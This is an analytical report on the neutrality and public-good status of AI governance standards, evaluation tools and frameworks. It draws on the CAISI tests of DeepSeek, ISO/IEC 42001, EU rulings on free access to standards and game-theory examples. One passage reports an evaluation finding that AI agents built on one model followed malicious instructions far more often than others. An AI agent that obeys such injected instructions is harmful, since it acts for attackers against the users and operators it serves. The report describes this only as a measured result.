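# Neutrality and public-good status of international AI governance standards and tools

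## The instruments, their sponsors and what neutral can mean

Governments, companies and international bodies manage artificial intelligence across borders partly through shared instruments: technical standards, tests of AI models and governance frameworks. Sponsors usually present these as neutral tools that benefit everyone, but other parties sometimes doubt this. In May 2026 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), placed the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the leading American models. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026), CAISI had committed to its set of tests beforehand and did not pick them by their results. The Decoder's news report on the ranking, *China is falling behind in the AI race*, countered that CAISI "likely has its own political agenda"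 and that an independent index showed a steady gap between the two countries, while CAISI showed a widening one.

These claims are about different things. CAISI defends how it chose its tests, the remark about an agenda concerns why it ran them, and the rival index bears on whether the result is right. A reader could suspect CAISI's motives and still believe that it chose its tests fairly and that its ranking is accurate.

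### Standards, tools and frameworks

An instrument is any standard, evaluation tool or governance framework offered for use across borders. Its sponsor is the state, company or body that pays for it, hosts it or leads the work.

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is a technical standard for managing AI. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) define a standard as a document that a recognised body approves by consensus and that sets out rules, guidelines or characteristics for common and repeated use. An organisation that adopts ISO/IEC 42001 must show that it can assess and reduce the risks of its AI systems, document its data well and communicate clearly with partners and customers. Organisations with high-risk systems must also control how they design and develop them, and assess their impact, according to *AI governance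 and standards* (2025), a policy paper from the International Chamber of Commerce, which represents businesses. Independent auditors can check whether an organisation meets these requirements, which cover how it runs its AI work and do not include a score that a model must reach.

Inspect is open-source evaluation software from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI systems. Anyone can use it to give a model tasks and score the answers. The American body CAISI used Inspect's ready-made agent, a program that lets a model alternate between reasoning and using software tools, for part of its evaluation of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro. Whoever runs an evaluation chooses the tasks, so a complaint about the tasks is not a complaint about Inspect.

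NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework in 2023 as voluntary governance guidance for organisations that build or use AI. The framework groups their work under four functions (govern, map, measure and manage) and does not give a pass or fail result. ICC points out that NIST's AI documents can stem from US executive orders and laws, but organisations in Canada and Latin America also use many of them.

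Different kinds of instruments are often used together. Roberts and Ziosi interviewed 50 experts on AI standards for their study *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?* They distinguish technical standards, which guide rules and processes, from technical specifications, which set finer requirements. A standard for shipping containers gives the dimensions and required performance, which is enough for a manufacturer to build one. An AI standard may require a company to evaluate its model without specifying how, and the company then uses somebody else's benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule). A sponsor's preferences can influence either the standard or the benchmark, and even a scrupulous committee that wrote the standard has no control over the benchmark.

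### Who makes them

ISO, IEC and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) are the main international bodies that write technical standards by a formal consensus procedure. ISO and IEC run a joint committee on AI, SC 42, in which each country has one vote. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) counts 48 participating members in SC 42, while Roberts and Ziosi give 45, plus 25 observers. ITU itself has 194 member states and more than a thousand member companies, universities and other organisations, and its AI standards deal mostly with networks. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) draws on practitioners instead of national delegations. One of its standards, IEEE 7003-2024, offers methods for dealing with bias.

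Europe has its own standards bodies, the European Committee for Standardization (CEN) and its electrotechnical counterpart CENELEC. Their joint AI committee dates from 2021 and has more than 300 experts from over 20 countries, by ITU's count. In May 2023 the European Commission asked the two bodies to write standards for the high-risk provisions of the EU's AI Act.

A formal ISO standard takes 18, 24 or 36 months to develop. Faster organisations now publish guidance, benchmarks and technical reports that often serve as standards without being called standards. Some of these organisations are government institutes, including the UK's AI Safety Institute, founded in November 2023 and renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and its American counterpart, CAISI. NIST reports that the institutes' International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science has published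 a list of key practices and open questions on measurement. In April 2026, *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a paper on strains in AI governance, described the network's coordinating role as increasingly nominal because the US had withdrawn from joint testing. That now seems too pessimistic, at least for the British and American institutes, which in July published a joint study of another Chinese model, NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

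Industry consortia also make instruments. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members develop advanced AI, issues technical reports. MLCommons, an engineering consortium, produces performance and safety benchmarks. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity works on ways to show where digital content came from. Intergovernmental bodies tend to write principles and codes. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) adopted AI principles in 2019. Its 38 members adhere to them, as do the EU and nine other countries. The G7 adopted a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI in 2023.

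### Standards that connect and standards that restrain

People's reasons for following a voluntary document depend on the problem it addresses. Abbott and Snidal, in *International "Standards" and International Governance*, contrast two structures from game theory. In a coordination problem, each party wants to do what the others do. In a prisoners' dilemma, each party does better by shirking, whatever the others do, although all would prefer that nobody shirked.

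Suppose two firms each earn 5 if their plugs match and nothing if they differ. Once both use the same design, a firm that abandons it alone loses 5, so the standard holds without enforcement. Suppose, by contrast, that two AI developers can each run safety tests. A round of tests costs the developer that runs it 3 and saves each developer 2 in lost public trust. If both test, each gets 2 + 2 − 3 = 1. If neither tests, each gets 0. If only one tests, it gets 2 − 3 = −1 and the other gets 2. Whatever the other does, each developer is better off by 1 if it skips the tests, so both skip, though both would be better off if both tested.

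Abbott and Snidal cross this contrast with another, between effects that come from technology or physical activity and effects that come from public policy. Roberts and Ziosi apply the resulting four categories to AI:

- Technological interconnectivity standards let systems work together at all, as a common gauge does for railways. ISO/IEC 19941, on cloud interoperability, is one.
- Transactional interconnectivity standards spare organisations the trouble of bargaining afresh each time. Licences that state the terms for sharing models and datasets do this for AI.
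- Physical externality standards limit harm that one party's conduct does to others. Pollution is the textbook case, and Roberts and Ziosi place AI safety and ethics standards here.
- Policy externality standards deal with the effects of one jurisdiction's laws on people elsewhere. Companies outside Europe that adapt to EU rules feel such effects, and a common standard can spare them from having to meet several regimes separately.

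Most AI standards so far belong to the last two categories, and many are meant to serve both purposes. Roberts and Ziosi saw little demand for interconnectivity standards because AI companies' systems mostly did not need to work together. That judgement may be becoming outdated, since AI agents that act for their users have to work with other people's software, and NIST describes an initiative to help the next generation of AI interoperate.

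Companies write interconnectivity standards largely unprompted, because a shared design opens markets. Standards that limit harm usually need a push from regulators, customers or concern for reputation. ISO tried to write standards for the internet but had little success, because companies and engineers backed a newer body, the Internet Engineering Task Force. Roberts and Ziosi argue that this precedent does not justify AI companies leaving the old bodies behind, because internet standards connected networks, whereas AI standards mostly restrain conduct, and companies have weaker reasons to write strict rules of that sort for themselves. Interviewees told Roberts and Ziosi that OpenAI and other advanced AI companies were largely absent from formal standards work.

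### How a voluntary document gains force

The strongest pressure to follow a standard comes from law. *Standards for Global Markets* (2010) explains that a standard is not binding until it becomes the technical basis for a law or regulation, which happens often. Citing a standard lets regulators use a committee's technical expertise instead of writing the details themselves.

The EU uses a softer form of the same mechanism. A harmonised standard is one that the Commission has requested and then cited in the EU's Official Journal. Authorities presume that a company following it meets the legal requirements it covers. A company may comply in another way, but must then show that it does. The standards are therefore formally voluntary, though Roberts and Ziosi call them de facto mandatory. An ISO or IEC document has this status only if the European standards bodies adopt it. They have decided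 to adopt some and found others inadequate for the AI Act, so two standards on the same subject can have very different standing in Europe.

Trade law adds gentler pressure. The World Trade Organization's agreement on technical barriers to trade encourages countries to base their technical regulations on international standards, and a WTO committee has set out six principles for developing such standards. A country may depart from a standard that would be ineffective or inappropriate for a legitimate policy aim. This exception is broad, and national rules diverge in practice. Even so, the agreement benefits a sponsor whose preferred text becomes the international standard, because a country that wants a different rule may have to explain why.

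Governments can also promote standards through their spending. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025), a report funded by Google.org, distinguishes the state's "power of the pen", which covers laws and regulations, from its "power of the purse", which includes conditions on what the state buys. ICC urges governments to put common standards into their purchasing rules instead of their own requirements. It argues that separate national requirements raise costs and slow the spread of AI, and that using common standards in purchasing would make small firms aware of standards they had no part in writing. ICC's members would also save money. Governments can also use purchasing rules to exclude products, and may cite an evaluation as the reason. *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (Axios, 2025) reports that after CAISI published an earlier study of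 DeepSeek models that year, Darin LaHood, a Republican congressman, told reporters he hoped it would win support for a bill to keep DeepSeek off government devices. The study itself had no legal force, but a legislature could give its findings legal effect.

Certification and customer demand also encourage companies to adopt standards. A company that passes an audit against ISO/IEC 42001 can show the certificate to buyers, and a large buyer can demand one from all its suppliers. Scholars named this pressure from large buyers after Walmart, whose size lets it change how its suppliers behave. It works less well for AI because buyers of general-purpose models come from every sector, so few of them can dictate terms to a developer. Certificates for models may also soon be out of date, because developers keep changing the models. For this reason, some of Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees preferred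 to certify organisations rather than models.

These channels have so far led few companies to adopt the standards. Interviewees said that, apart from ISO/IEC 42001, adoption was generally low, partly because overlapping documents from several bodies left companies unsure which to follow. No public dataset records who has adopted which AI standard, so this evidence comes only from insiders. It is fairly credible because they reported low adoption even though people who write standards have every reason to report success.

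### What sponsors want

Sponsors have reason to shape a document that can acquire this much force. Their interests may be strategic, industrial or normative, and they often have more than one.

A strategic interest concerns a state's power and security relative to other states. American officials have been open about theirs. In NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the press release for the 2025 study, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked "setting the standards" to continued US leadership in AI. China's 2017 development plan aimed to make the country the world's primary centre of AI innovation by 2030, and Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) reports that Beijing now wants to set the rules for AI use as its models catch up. (WAICO is the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed in 2025.) Britain's institute began with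 a broad safety mandate and moved towards national security. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* judges it more transparent than any voluntary regime because it publishes evaluations and open-source software. Critics in Parliament, however, have questioned its independence.

An industrial interest concerns the sales, costs and market position of a firm or a country's industry. Companies have such interests, and governments have them on behalf of their industries, sometimes in the same department that does the measuring. For example, *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda*, from the Federation of American Scientists, lists methods of evaluating models, international standards and the promotion of AI exports among the US Commerce Department's tasks under the federal AI Action Plan. ICC complains, fairly, that some participants use standards projects to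 pursue their own policy or trade interests, and the same complaint applies to businesses.

A normative interest is an interest in having one's own values become the common rule. It need not be selfish. A government that wants human rights in a global framework may gain nothing except seeing its values adopted, but governments with different values will still notice whose values they are. Tests can also carry values. *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap* (2026) warns that benchmarks and scoring rules may "encode narrow conceptions of success" and asks evaluators of AI for diplomacy to specify whose objectives an evaluation represents.

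None of these interests proves that an instrument is biased. A police force has an interest in convictions, but its breathalysers may still be accurate. Lutnick's statement is good evidence of what the department hoped to gain, but only the tests themselves can show whether CAISI rated DeepSeek lower than it deserved. In *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, Hartford (2025), who has his own stake as a developer of openly available models, is too quick to read the statement as a sign that the 2025 evaluation was "industrial policy, not neutral evaluation".

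### Four senses of neutral

Political philosophers faced a similar difficulty in asking whether a state can be neutral between religions and ways of life. *Liberal Neutrality*, an essay on that debate, distinguishes neutrality as a limit on the reasons for state action from the demand that its effects be neutral, and notes that other writers locate neutrality in the legislators' aims. Arneson (1990), in *Neutrality and Utility*, uses aims to describe the tolerant state, which does not pursue policies designed to favour one sect over another. Reasons, effects and aims thus give three separate senses of neutrality, and the fairness of the procedure, on which standards bodies rest much of their reputation, is a fourth.

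*Procedural neutrality* means that the rules for making an instrument give no participant a built-in advantage. The ISO and IEC rule of one vote per country meets this test, even though some countries send much larger delegations than others.

*Neutrality of aim* means that nobody made the instrument to advantage a particular party or set of values. Evidence about aims comes from mandates, funding terms and what sponsors say in public.

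*Neutrality of justification* means that parties with different interests and values can accept the reasons for the instrument. The same document may offer some reasons that meet this standard and others that don't. The 2025 press release reports that agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions than agents running on leading US models. A user in Brazil or Indonesia can weigh that finding as well as an American can. The release also cites continued US leadership, which is a reason mainly for Americans.

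*Neutrality of effect* means that the instrument does not in practice leave some parties better placed than others. Every ranking puts somebody on top, so the sensible requirement for rankings is that no developer gains or loses for reasons unrelated to what the test is supposed to measure.

An instrument can easily be neutral in one sense but not in another. The US four-fifths rule treats it as a sign of discrimination if an employer accepts applicants from one group at less than 80% of the rate for the most favoured group. Accepting 35% from one group and 50% from the most favoured gives a ratio of 70%, which suggests a problem. One of Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees said that a standard built on this rule would be illegal to deploy in the UK, because British equality law differs. Suppose the members of SC 42 adopted such a standard anyway, with one vote per country and no intention of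 harming British firms. The procedure and aim would be neutral, but the effect would not, because an American company could apply the standard at home and a British one could not.

Whether an instrument is open to all is separate from whether it favours some of its users. Anyone may download Inspect, but someone could still use it to run tasks that suit one developer's models. CAISI keeps its programming test PortBench private, but a private test can treat every developer alike provided that none of them has seen the questions. Hartford's objections to the 2025 evaluation include both kinds. He complains that CAISI used secret benchmarks that outsiders cannot reproduce, and that it did not test American models for American bias. Publishing every question would resolve only the first complaint.

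## Which parts of a standard or tool are public goods

Sponsors often call an instrument a public good because anyone may use it. Economists use the term more narrowly, and by their test most instruments are only partly public goods. Inspect is free, for example, but a ministry that wants to run it on a large model still needs computers and staff, which nobody else can use at the same time.

### The economist's test

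A good is rival if one party's use leaves less of it for others, and excludable if somebody can feasibly keep others from using it. Combining these two properties gives four kinds of good. In *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025) drew on climate change, nuclear safety and global health to ask how well the idea of a public good suits AI safety. The examples from outside AI in this table come from that paper.

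| | Excludable | Not excludable |
|---|---|---|
| **Rival** | Private good: a cross-border oil reserve; an hour on an AI chip | Common good: ocean fish stocks; the time of volunteers who answer questions about open-source code |
| **Not rival** | Club good: satellite networks, academic journals; a standard on sale for a fee | Public good: a stable climate; a published test result |

The word "good" implies no approval here. A published recipe for a nerve agent is neither rival nor excludable.

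Whether people can be excluded from using a good depends on law, technology and the owner's decisions. Copyright lets a publisher charge for a text that costs almost nothing to copy. If the publisher decides not to charge, the text works like a public good for as long as that decision lasts. Nobody can start charging for a stable climate, but a sponsor that gives away the first version of a tool can charge for the second.

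### When a public good is worth its cost

The economist Paul Samuelson gave the standard condition for supplying a public good in *The Pure Theory of Public Expenditure* (1954). Only one person can eat a loaf of bread, so it is worth baking if somebody values it above its cost. Everybody uses the same unit of a public good, so the benefits to all its users add up. If the benefits to the n users are B₁, B₂ and so on, and the cost is C, the good is worth providing when

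B₁ + B₂ + … + Bₙ > C.

Where the amount can vary, supply should grow until the users' combined benefit from one more unit equals the cost of that unit.

Suppose a test suite costs 10 million to build and is worth 4 million to each of five countries. A country that built it alone would lose 6 million, so none does. Yet the total benefit is 20 million, twice the cost, and if each country paid 2 million, each would come out 2 million ahead. The trouble is that each would do better still if the others paid. Four countries could cover the cost at 2.5 million each and gain 1.5 million apiece, while the fifth gained the full 4 million. If all five hold out for that, nobody builds the suite. (Had one country valued it at more than 10 million, that country would have built it regardless, and the five would be what the economist Mancur Olson called a privileged group.)

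The condition also shows when to stop adding tests. If an extra set costs 6 million and is worth 1 million to each of the five countries, its total benefit is 5 million. The countries should not build it, even though each would benefit from having it for free.

The condition is hard to apply because, as Samuelson recognised, users have reason to misstate what a good is worth to them. A country saves money by understating its benefit if its contribution depends on that figure, but gains by overstating it if it expects others to pay. Sponsors' estimates of the worldwide benefit of their own instruments deserve similar caution.

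The sum also doesn't depend on who gets the benefits. Suppose a different suite, also costing 10 million, is worth 6 million to each of four countries and minus 3 million to a fifth, because it puts that country's developers at an unfair disadvantage. The total is 21 million, so this suite passes by a wider margin than the first. An instrument can therefore be a public good, and well worth its cost, without being neutral in effect.

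### Taking an instrument apart

Most instruments combine several goods of different kinds.

| Part | Rival? | Excludable? | Kind of good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text of a standard | No | Yes, through copyright | Club good while the publisher sells it |
| Code of a test tool | No | Yes, until the owner releases it | Public good in practice under an open licence |
| Hidden test set | Slightly, because use wears out its secrecy | Yes, and it must stay so | Club good |
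| Computing power and experts | Yes | Yes | Private good |
| Certificate | Yes | Yes | Private good |
| Published result | No | No | Public good |
| Reduction in risk | No | Usually not | Public good |

Reading a standard does not use it up, so the only purpose of a price is to raise money. Suppose a committee spends 600,000 euros on a standard that 10,000 firms could use. Half of them would pay up to 200 euros for a copy and half up to 50 euros. At 150 euros, 5,000 firms buy it and the publisher takes in 750,000 euros, which covers the work. The other 5,000 firms lose benefits worth 250,000 euros that would have cost almost nothing to supply. At 50 euros, every firm buys a copy, but the publisher takes in only 500,000 euros and makes a loss. The standard easily passes Samuelson's condition, since its total value of 1.25 million euros is more than twice its cost. But no single price both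 covers that cost and reaches every firm, so without a subsidy some firms will miss out.

Code is similar, except that sponsors more often give it away. Blomquist and colleagues point out that open evaluation tools differ from natural commons because people have to make and maintain them. Even when the code is non-rival, the time programmers spend maintaining it is rival because they can't use that time for other work.

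Computing power, research funding and specialist staff are rival and excludable. An evaluator who spends a week on one model cannot spend that week on another. Expertise also remains concentrated in particular institutions and regions, so two countries with the same free software may get very different use out of it.

A certificate is a private good for the company that holds it. No other company can present it as its own, auditors have limited hours, and a certificate is less useful for winning business once every competitor has one. But any number of buyers can rely on the information that a company has passed an audit.

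Published results are probably the clearest public good a standard or tool can supply. A reader in Nairobi can use CAISI's finding about DeepSeek V4 Pro as easily as one in Washington, and CAISI can no longer take it back. The finding was excludable until CAISI published it, and a government may publish some results and keep others for its own officials.

Reductions in risk usually spread the same way. If a test leads a developer to fix a flaw that would have helped criminals attack hospitals, hospitals benefit even in countries that paid nothing towards the test. But some reductions stay local. For example, a hospital that tests its own diagnostic software mainly protects its own patients.

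A sponsor that calls its tool a public good is therefore usually right about the code and the safety it hopes to produce. But users still have to pay or compete for much of what they need to achieve that safety with the code.

### Why a hidden test set has to exclude people

Testers keep some test sets secret so that developers cannot train their models on them. A score is useful only as an estimate of how a model would do on similar questions it was not trained on, and it no longer provides that estimate if the model has learned the answers.

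Suppose a test has 200 questions, and two models can each solve 60% of questions of that kind. Both should score about 120. If 50 of the questions leak and one developer trains its model on the answers, that model gets all 50 right, plus 60% of the other 150, for a total of 140. Its score rises from 60% to 70% with no change in its ability, and it now ranks above the other model. If all 200 questions leak and both developers train on them, both models score 100%, and a much weaker model might too. This can happen without any intent to cheat, because developers take much of their training data from the web, where published questions and answers tend to end up.

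Full openness can therefore destroy the test's value. If the testers publish their 200 questions, everyone can have the test, but it soon measures very little. The testers can instead keep the questions secret and publish the scores, so that fewer people see the test but everyone can use the results.

Each use of a secret test set may also make it less secret. To test a model that runs only on its developer's computers, testers must send it the questions, and the developer could keep a copy. Contracts can forbid this, but outsiders would struggle to check compliance. The set is therefore slightly rival, and testers have to keep writing new questions.

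Keeping test questions secret prevents outsiders from checking them for errors or slant. Hartford's complaint about CAISI's secret benchmarks was therefore reasonable, even if publishing them all would have been the wrong remedy. Testers can publish sample questions and the scoring method, release retired questions, and let independent examiners inspect the current set in confidence. These measures help a good deal, but somebody still has to choose the examiners, and a developer from a rival country may not trust the choice.

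### The core good and the tools that supply it

A secret test can help supply a public good without being one itself. Blomquist and colleagues distinguish a core good from the tools that help supply it. The tools may be rival or excludable while the core good remains public. In health, the core good is a set of conditions that support human health, including freedom from pandemics, and the tools include early warning systems and research facilities. In one of their versions for AI, the core good is safe and controllable AI systems, and the tools include assessment frameworks and verification protocols.

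Blomquist and colleagues also describe three layers. The technical layer contains the basic safety and reliability of AI systems, along with open evaluation tools and safety protocols that people can share without loss. The knowledge layer contains scientific understanding and the ability to govern AI, though they leave open whether these are public goods themselves or only tools for supplying safety. The institutional layer contains governance frameworks and practices such as incident response plans. One country can adopt these without making them less useful to another, although the people able to implement them may be scarce.

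The distinction between the core good and tools is more useful than the division into layers, because the technical layer includes both reliable AI systems, which are a goal, and testing frameworks, which are a means to that goal. Classifying a particular instrument works better part by part.

Public goods also differ in how countries' efforts combine. Blomquist and colleagues distinguish goods that need contributions from many parties, goods that depend on the weakest contributor, and goods that a single breakthrough can supply to everyone. A test suite is close to the third kind, since one excellent suite may be enough for the world, but the safety it is meant to produce may depend on the weakest contributor. Suppose four countries test their developers' models to a level of 90 out of 100 and a fifth only to 20. If a dangerous model from any one of them could harm them all, their real protection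 is closer to 20 than to the average of 76. Free code will not raise that protection much if the fifth country has nobody to run the tests.

Another difficulty is that safety and capability work overlap, which Blomquist and colleagues call the "safety-capability paradox". Methods for understanding what happens inside a model may help people supervise it and also help developers build stronger ones. Some safety work, such as incident plans, access controls and tools that detect harmful content, is fairly easy to separate from capability work, but other work, such as research on aligning advanced models with human intentions, is not. Within evaluation, Blomquist and colleagues count testing protocols for safety properties as separable, but evaluation frameworks that need sophisticated AI reasoning as closely tied to capability.

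This overlap gives states a reason to withhold tools whose release would make AI safer for everyone. In the example of the test suite worth 4 million to each of five countries, sharing it might also shift a strategic advantage worth 5 million from one country to a rival. The rival's gain would cancel the first country's loss, so the worldwide benefit would stay at 20 million and the suite would still meet Samuelson's condition. But the first country would lose 1 million overall even if others paid for the suite, so it would probably oppose sharing. Blomquist and colleagues suggest separating out the parts that do little for capability, and sharing sensitive parts through trusted intermediaries or selective disclosure. They also warn of "safety-washing", in which developers describe gains in capability as gains in safety. A sponsor could misdescribe an evaluation tool in the same way.

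### How public statements use the term

Three international statements from September 2024 attach the phrase "global public good" to different things.

Nathan Gardels's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* reproduces a statement from a Venice meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), which bring together leading AI scientists from China and the West. Gardels co-founded the institute that hosted the meeting. The scientists called for AI safety to be recognized as a global public good because the risks of AI are global. Their use of the term is close to the economist's, since they had in mind catastrophes that would affect everybody. They also proposed international funds for safety and verification research, which should eventually reach a third of spending on AI research and development. Pooled funds are a standard answer to the problem of the five countries. The scientists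 also suggested that states could make market access conditional on compliance with global standards. Market access is excludable, so states can withhold it from those who would otherwise enjoy the safety without contributing.

The Manhattan Declaration came from 21 researchers and policy specialists at the UN General Assembly. Blomquist and colleagues describe its aim as promoting AI as a global public good, but in their comparison of the statements they say it treats scientific knowledge as the main public good. These claims are quite different because a published scientific finding about AI is a textbook public good, whereas an AI system needs chips and electricity for every answer and its owner can refuse to serve anyone.

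In *Governing AI for Humanity*, the UN's High-Level Advisory Body on AI thought pooled scientific knowledge would allow "joint investment in a global public good". It recommended an international scientific panel, an exchange on AI standards, a capacity development network and a global fund. Blomquist and colleagues read the report as also extending the idea of a public good to standards and capacity. Capacity is the doubtful case because it consists largely of trained people and computing power, which are private goods in the economist's sense. They remain so even though fairness and development may be excellent reasons to share them with poorer countries.

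A government could sign all three statements and still leave its obligations undefined. If the good is safety, the main duty may be restraint by the leading developers. If it is knowledge, a duty to publish follows more naturally, and if it is capacity, a duty to pay. Chinese officials' phrase "international public good" raises similar questions. Blomquist and colleagues also worry that the label could spread responsibility too thinly. A handful of companies and states build the most advanced systems, and calling the safety of those systems everybody's concern may weaken the demands on the few who build them.

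### Digital public goods

The Digital Public Goods Alliance, an initiative backed by governments and UN agencies, uses the term "digital public goods" in a different sense, for software, data, AI systems and content that meet its Digital Public Goods Standard, and keeps a registry of them. Applicants must show that their project is relevant to the UN's Sustainable Development Goals, has an approved open licence, a clear owner and documentation, and does not lock users into a closed component. They must also show that people can extract its non-personal data, and that it complies with privacy law, follows recognised good practice and takes steps to prevent harm.

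These criteria do not include rivalry, and for software and text they hardly need to, because copying leaves the original intact. An open licence also removes most of the exclusion, so the two definitions overlap a good deal for such products. They differ over harm, since the nerve agent recipe has both of the economist's properties but could not enter the registry. They also differ over anything that is not a digital product, such as a lower risk of catastrophe, which may be the most important public good in the field but cannot be licensed.

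The Alliance's criteria would favour AI tools such as Inspect, although Inspect's sponsor would still have to show a link to the development goals. A hidden test set would fail because of its licence, however much it improved safety. A standard that readers must buy, or may not copy, would also fail. Registration is therefore good evidence that a tool is open and documented. It is much weaker evidence that the tool favours none of its users, and no evidence of whether they can afford the computers to run it.

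### Free access to European standards

European courts and lawmakers have been arguing over whether people must pay to read standards that have legal effect. Public.Resource.Org, an American non-profit that publishes laws and standards online, and the Irish group Right to Know asked the European Commission for four harmonised standards. The Commission refused, and the EU's General Court upheld the refusal. On 5 March 2024 the Court of Justice overturned that judgment and annulled the Commission's decision.

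In *Copyright protection of Harmonized Standards not in question* (2024), the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC stressed that their defeat was limited. They accepted that the Court had found an overriding public interest in disclosure, but noted that it had not followed its Advocate General, who wanted to deny harmonised standards copyright altogether. In their view, copyright could still limit what people do with the documents they receive. Much of their concern is financial, because standards organisations rely on sales to fund their work, as Kanevskaia explains in *Is it really all about the money*, a case note on the ruling. By contrast, the applicants' lawyers said that national standards organisations would no longer be able to sell these documents and that the system needed a "full reset", according to Euronews' *Court ruling casts doubt on bloc's standards bodies funding*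 (2024).

The ruling supported neither side completely. The Court reasoned that harmonised standards form part of EU law, which is a strong ground for letting people read them. But the ruling left two questions open, according to Verfassungsblog (2024): whether the EU must publish the standards in full or only supply them on request, and whether they remain under copyright. A right to read a text does not include a right to copy or adapt it, so the ruling ended one form of exclusion but may have left others. National bodies then set up platforms for access, according to IBF Solutions' *New ruling in the case of ‘Free access to harmonised standards’*.

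ISO and IEC sued the Commission after it decided in September 2024 to release some of their international standards. *Action brought on 6 December 2024* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2025) lists their arguments that the earlier ruling covered only European harmonised standards, that disclosure would seriously damage their commercial interests, and that the Commission owed them compensation. They also object that the Commission would release the documents to anyone in the world, including people whom EU law does not bind. This last objection has some force because European harmonised standards are often largely identical to international ones, so a free copy in Europe can undercut sales everywhere. Yet worldwide access is also desirable in a public good, provided that somebody pays for the writing. The General Court does not seem to have ruled yet.

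In April 2026, the Court of Justice of the European Union addressed payment for access to standards in a case about cigarettes. An EU directive limits their emissions of tar, nicotine and carbon monoxide, and refers to ISO standards for the method of measurement. A Dutch foundation against youth smoking wanted filter cigarettes withdrawn from sale. In *Harmful substances emitted by filter cigarettes* (2026), the Court held that access to such standards must be "general, effective, without charge and non-discriminatory", and that the EU must bear the cost of providing it. But because all parties had seen the ISO standards, the foundation could not rely on a different method of measurement.

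The second finding matters for neutrality because a Rotterdam court had earlier held that the ISO method did not take enough account of how smokers cover part of the filter, and so might understate what they inhale. If that court was right, the method favours cigarette makers. The parties challenging the foundation included Philip Morris and British American Tobacco companies, according to the notice in the Official Journal of the European Union (2026). Free access let the foundation read and criticise the method, but not avoid it.

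CEN and CENELEC (2026) welcomed this judgment too, and again said that it did not affect copyright. By then the Commission was preparing to change the law. At a hearing in March 2026, the Commission official Guillaume Roty said that one aim of the revision was to implement the Court's rulings, according to the European Economic and Social Committee (EESC, 2026). He summarised them as requiring standards to be public, free and accessible. This is broader than the Court's decisions, which concerned standards with a role in EU law.

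The Commission's proposal, published on 6 October 2026, would write free access to standards developed under EU law into legislation and provide the standards through dedicated repositories, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures*. According to Gândul's *UE vrea să taie 300 milioane de euro pe an*, a Romanian news report, some 3,650 of about 27,000 European standards (about 14%) are harmonised and would become free. The European Parliament and the Council still have to approve the proposal.

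For AI, the reform would open the harmonised standards that support the AI Act. It would open ISO/IEC 42001 only if that standard became one of them. Companies would still pay for auditors, certificates and the computing power to run tests. Taking part in writing standards also costs money, and Eunews' *Technical standards for businesses* (2026) reports that the proposal would oblige national bodies to reduce this cost for small and medium-sized firms. The *Joint position paper on the proposal for a New Standardisation Regulation* (2026), by Small Business Standards and two other associations, welcomes the proposal's objectives but calls for stronger representation of small firms in the standardisation process.

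## Why a shared standard can help everyone and still favour its sponsor

Even a standard that everybody can read for free has to follow one design, and parties that all want a common standard may each be better off with a different one. This creates a distributional conflict, a dispute over which of several mutually beneficial arrangements to adopt. The political scientist Stephen Krasner made the classic case for the importance of such conflicts in *Global Communications and National Power* (1991), which covers broadcasting, the radio spectrum, telecommunications and remote sensing (observing the Earth from satellites). Krasner thought that states in these fields were arguing over points on the Pareto frontier, where nobody can gain unless somebody else loses, rather than trying to fix a market failure, where the outcome could be improved for everyone. Which point they reached depended on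 their interests and relative power.

### Two good outcomes and one dispute

Suppose two countries, Arden and Belmont, are choosing between standards A and B. Arden's firms already follow practices close to A, and Belmont's follow practices close to B. Arden's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Belmont adopts A | Belmont adopts B |
|---|---|---|
| **Arden adopts A** | 5, 3 | 1, 1 |
| **Arden adopts B** | 1, 1 | 3, 5 |

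Both countries do better with either common standard than with two separate ones. If Arden adopts A, Belmont gets 3 by following and 1 by holding out. If Belmont adopts B, Arden faces the same payoffs. Both common standards are equilibria because neither country can gain by changing its choice alone, and the payoffs don't show which will occur.

Belmont gets 3 under A, compared with 1 without a common standard and 5 under B. Arden's officials can therefore truthfully claim that A makes Belmont better off, but Belmont's officials are also right to complain that they would have gained more from B.

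Game theorists used to call this game the battle of the sexes. Farrell (2024), in *How the Battle of the Sexes sheds light on the battle of the sexes*, connects it to the political scientist Jack Knight's argument that power matters more to how social rules emerge than most economists think. One form of power is the ability to commit first. If Arden writes A into its law before Belmont has decided, Belmont's best reply is to accept A. Arden then gets 5 even if A is no better designed than B.

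If neither country can commit first, each may hold out in the hope that the other will give in. The game has another equilibrium that represents this standoff, in which each country chooses at random with fixed probabilities. Let q be the probability that Belmont adopts A. Arden then expects

- from adopting A: 5q + 1(1 − q) = 1 + 4q
- from adopting B: 1q + 3(1 − q) = 3 − 2q

Arden is willing to leave its choice to chance only if these are equal, which gives 6q = 2, so q = 1/3. Belmont therefore plays its own favourite, B, with probability 2/3. By symmetry, Arden plays A with probability 2/3.

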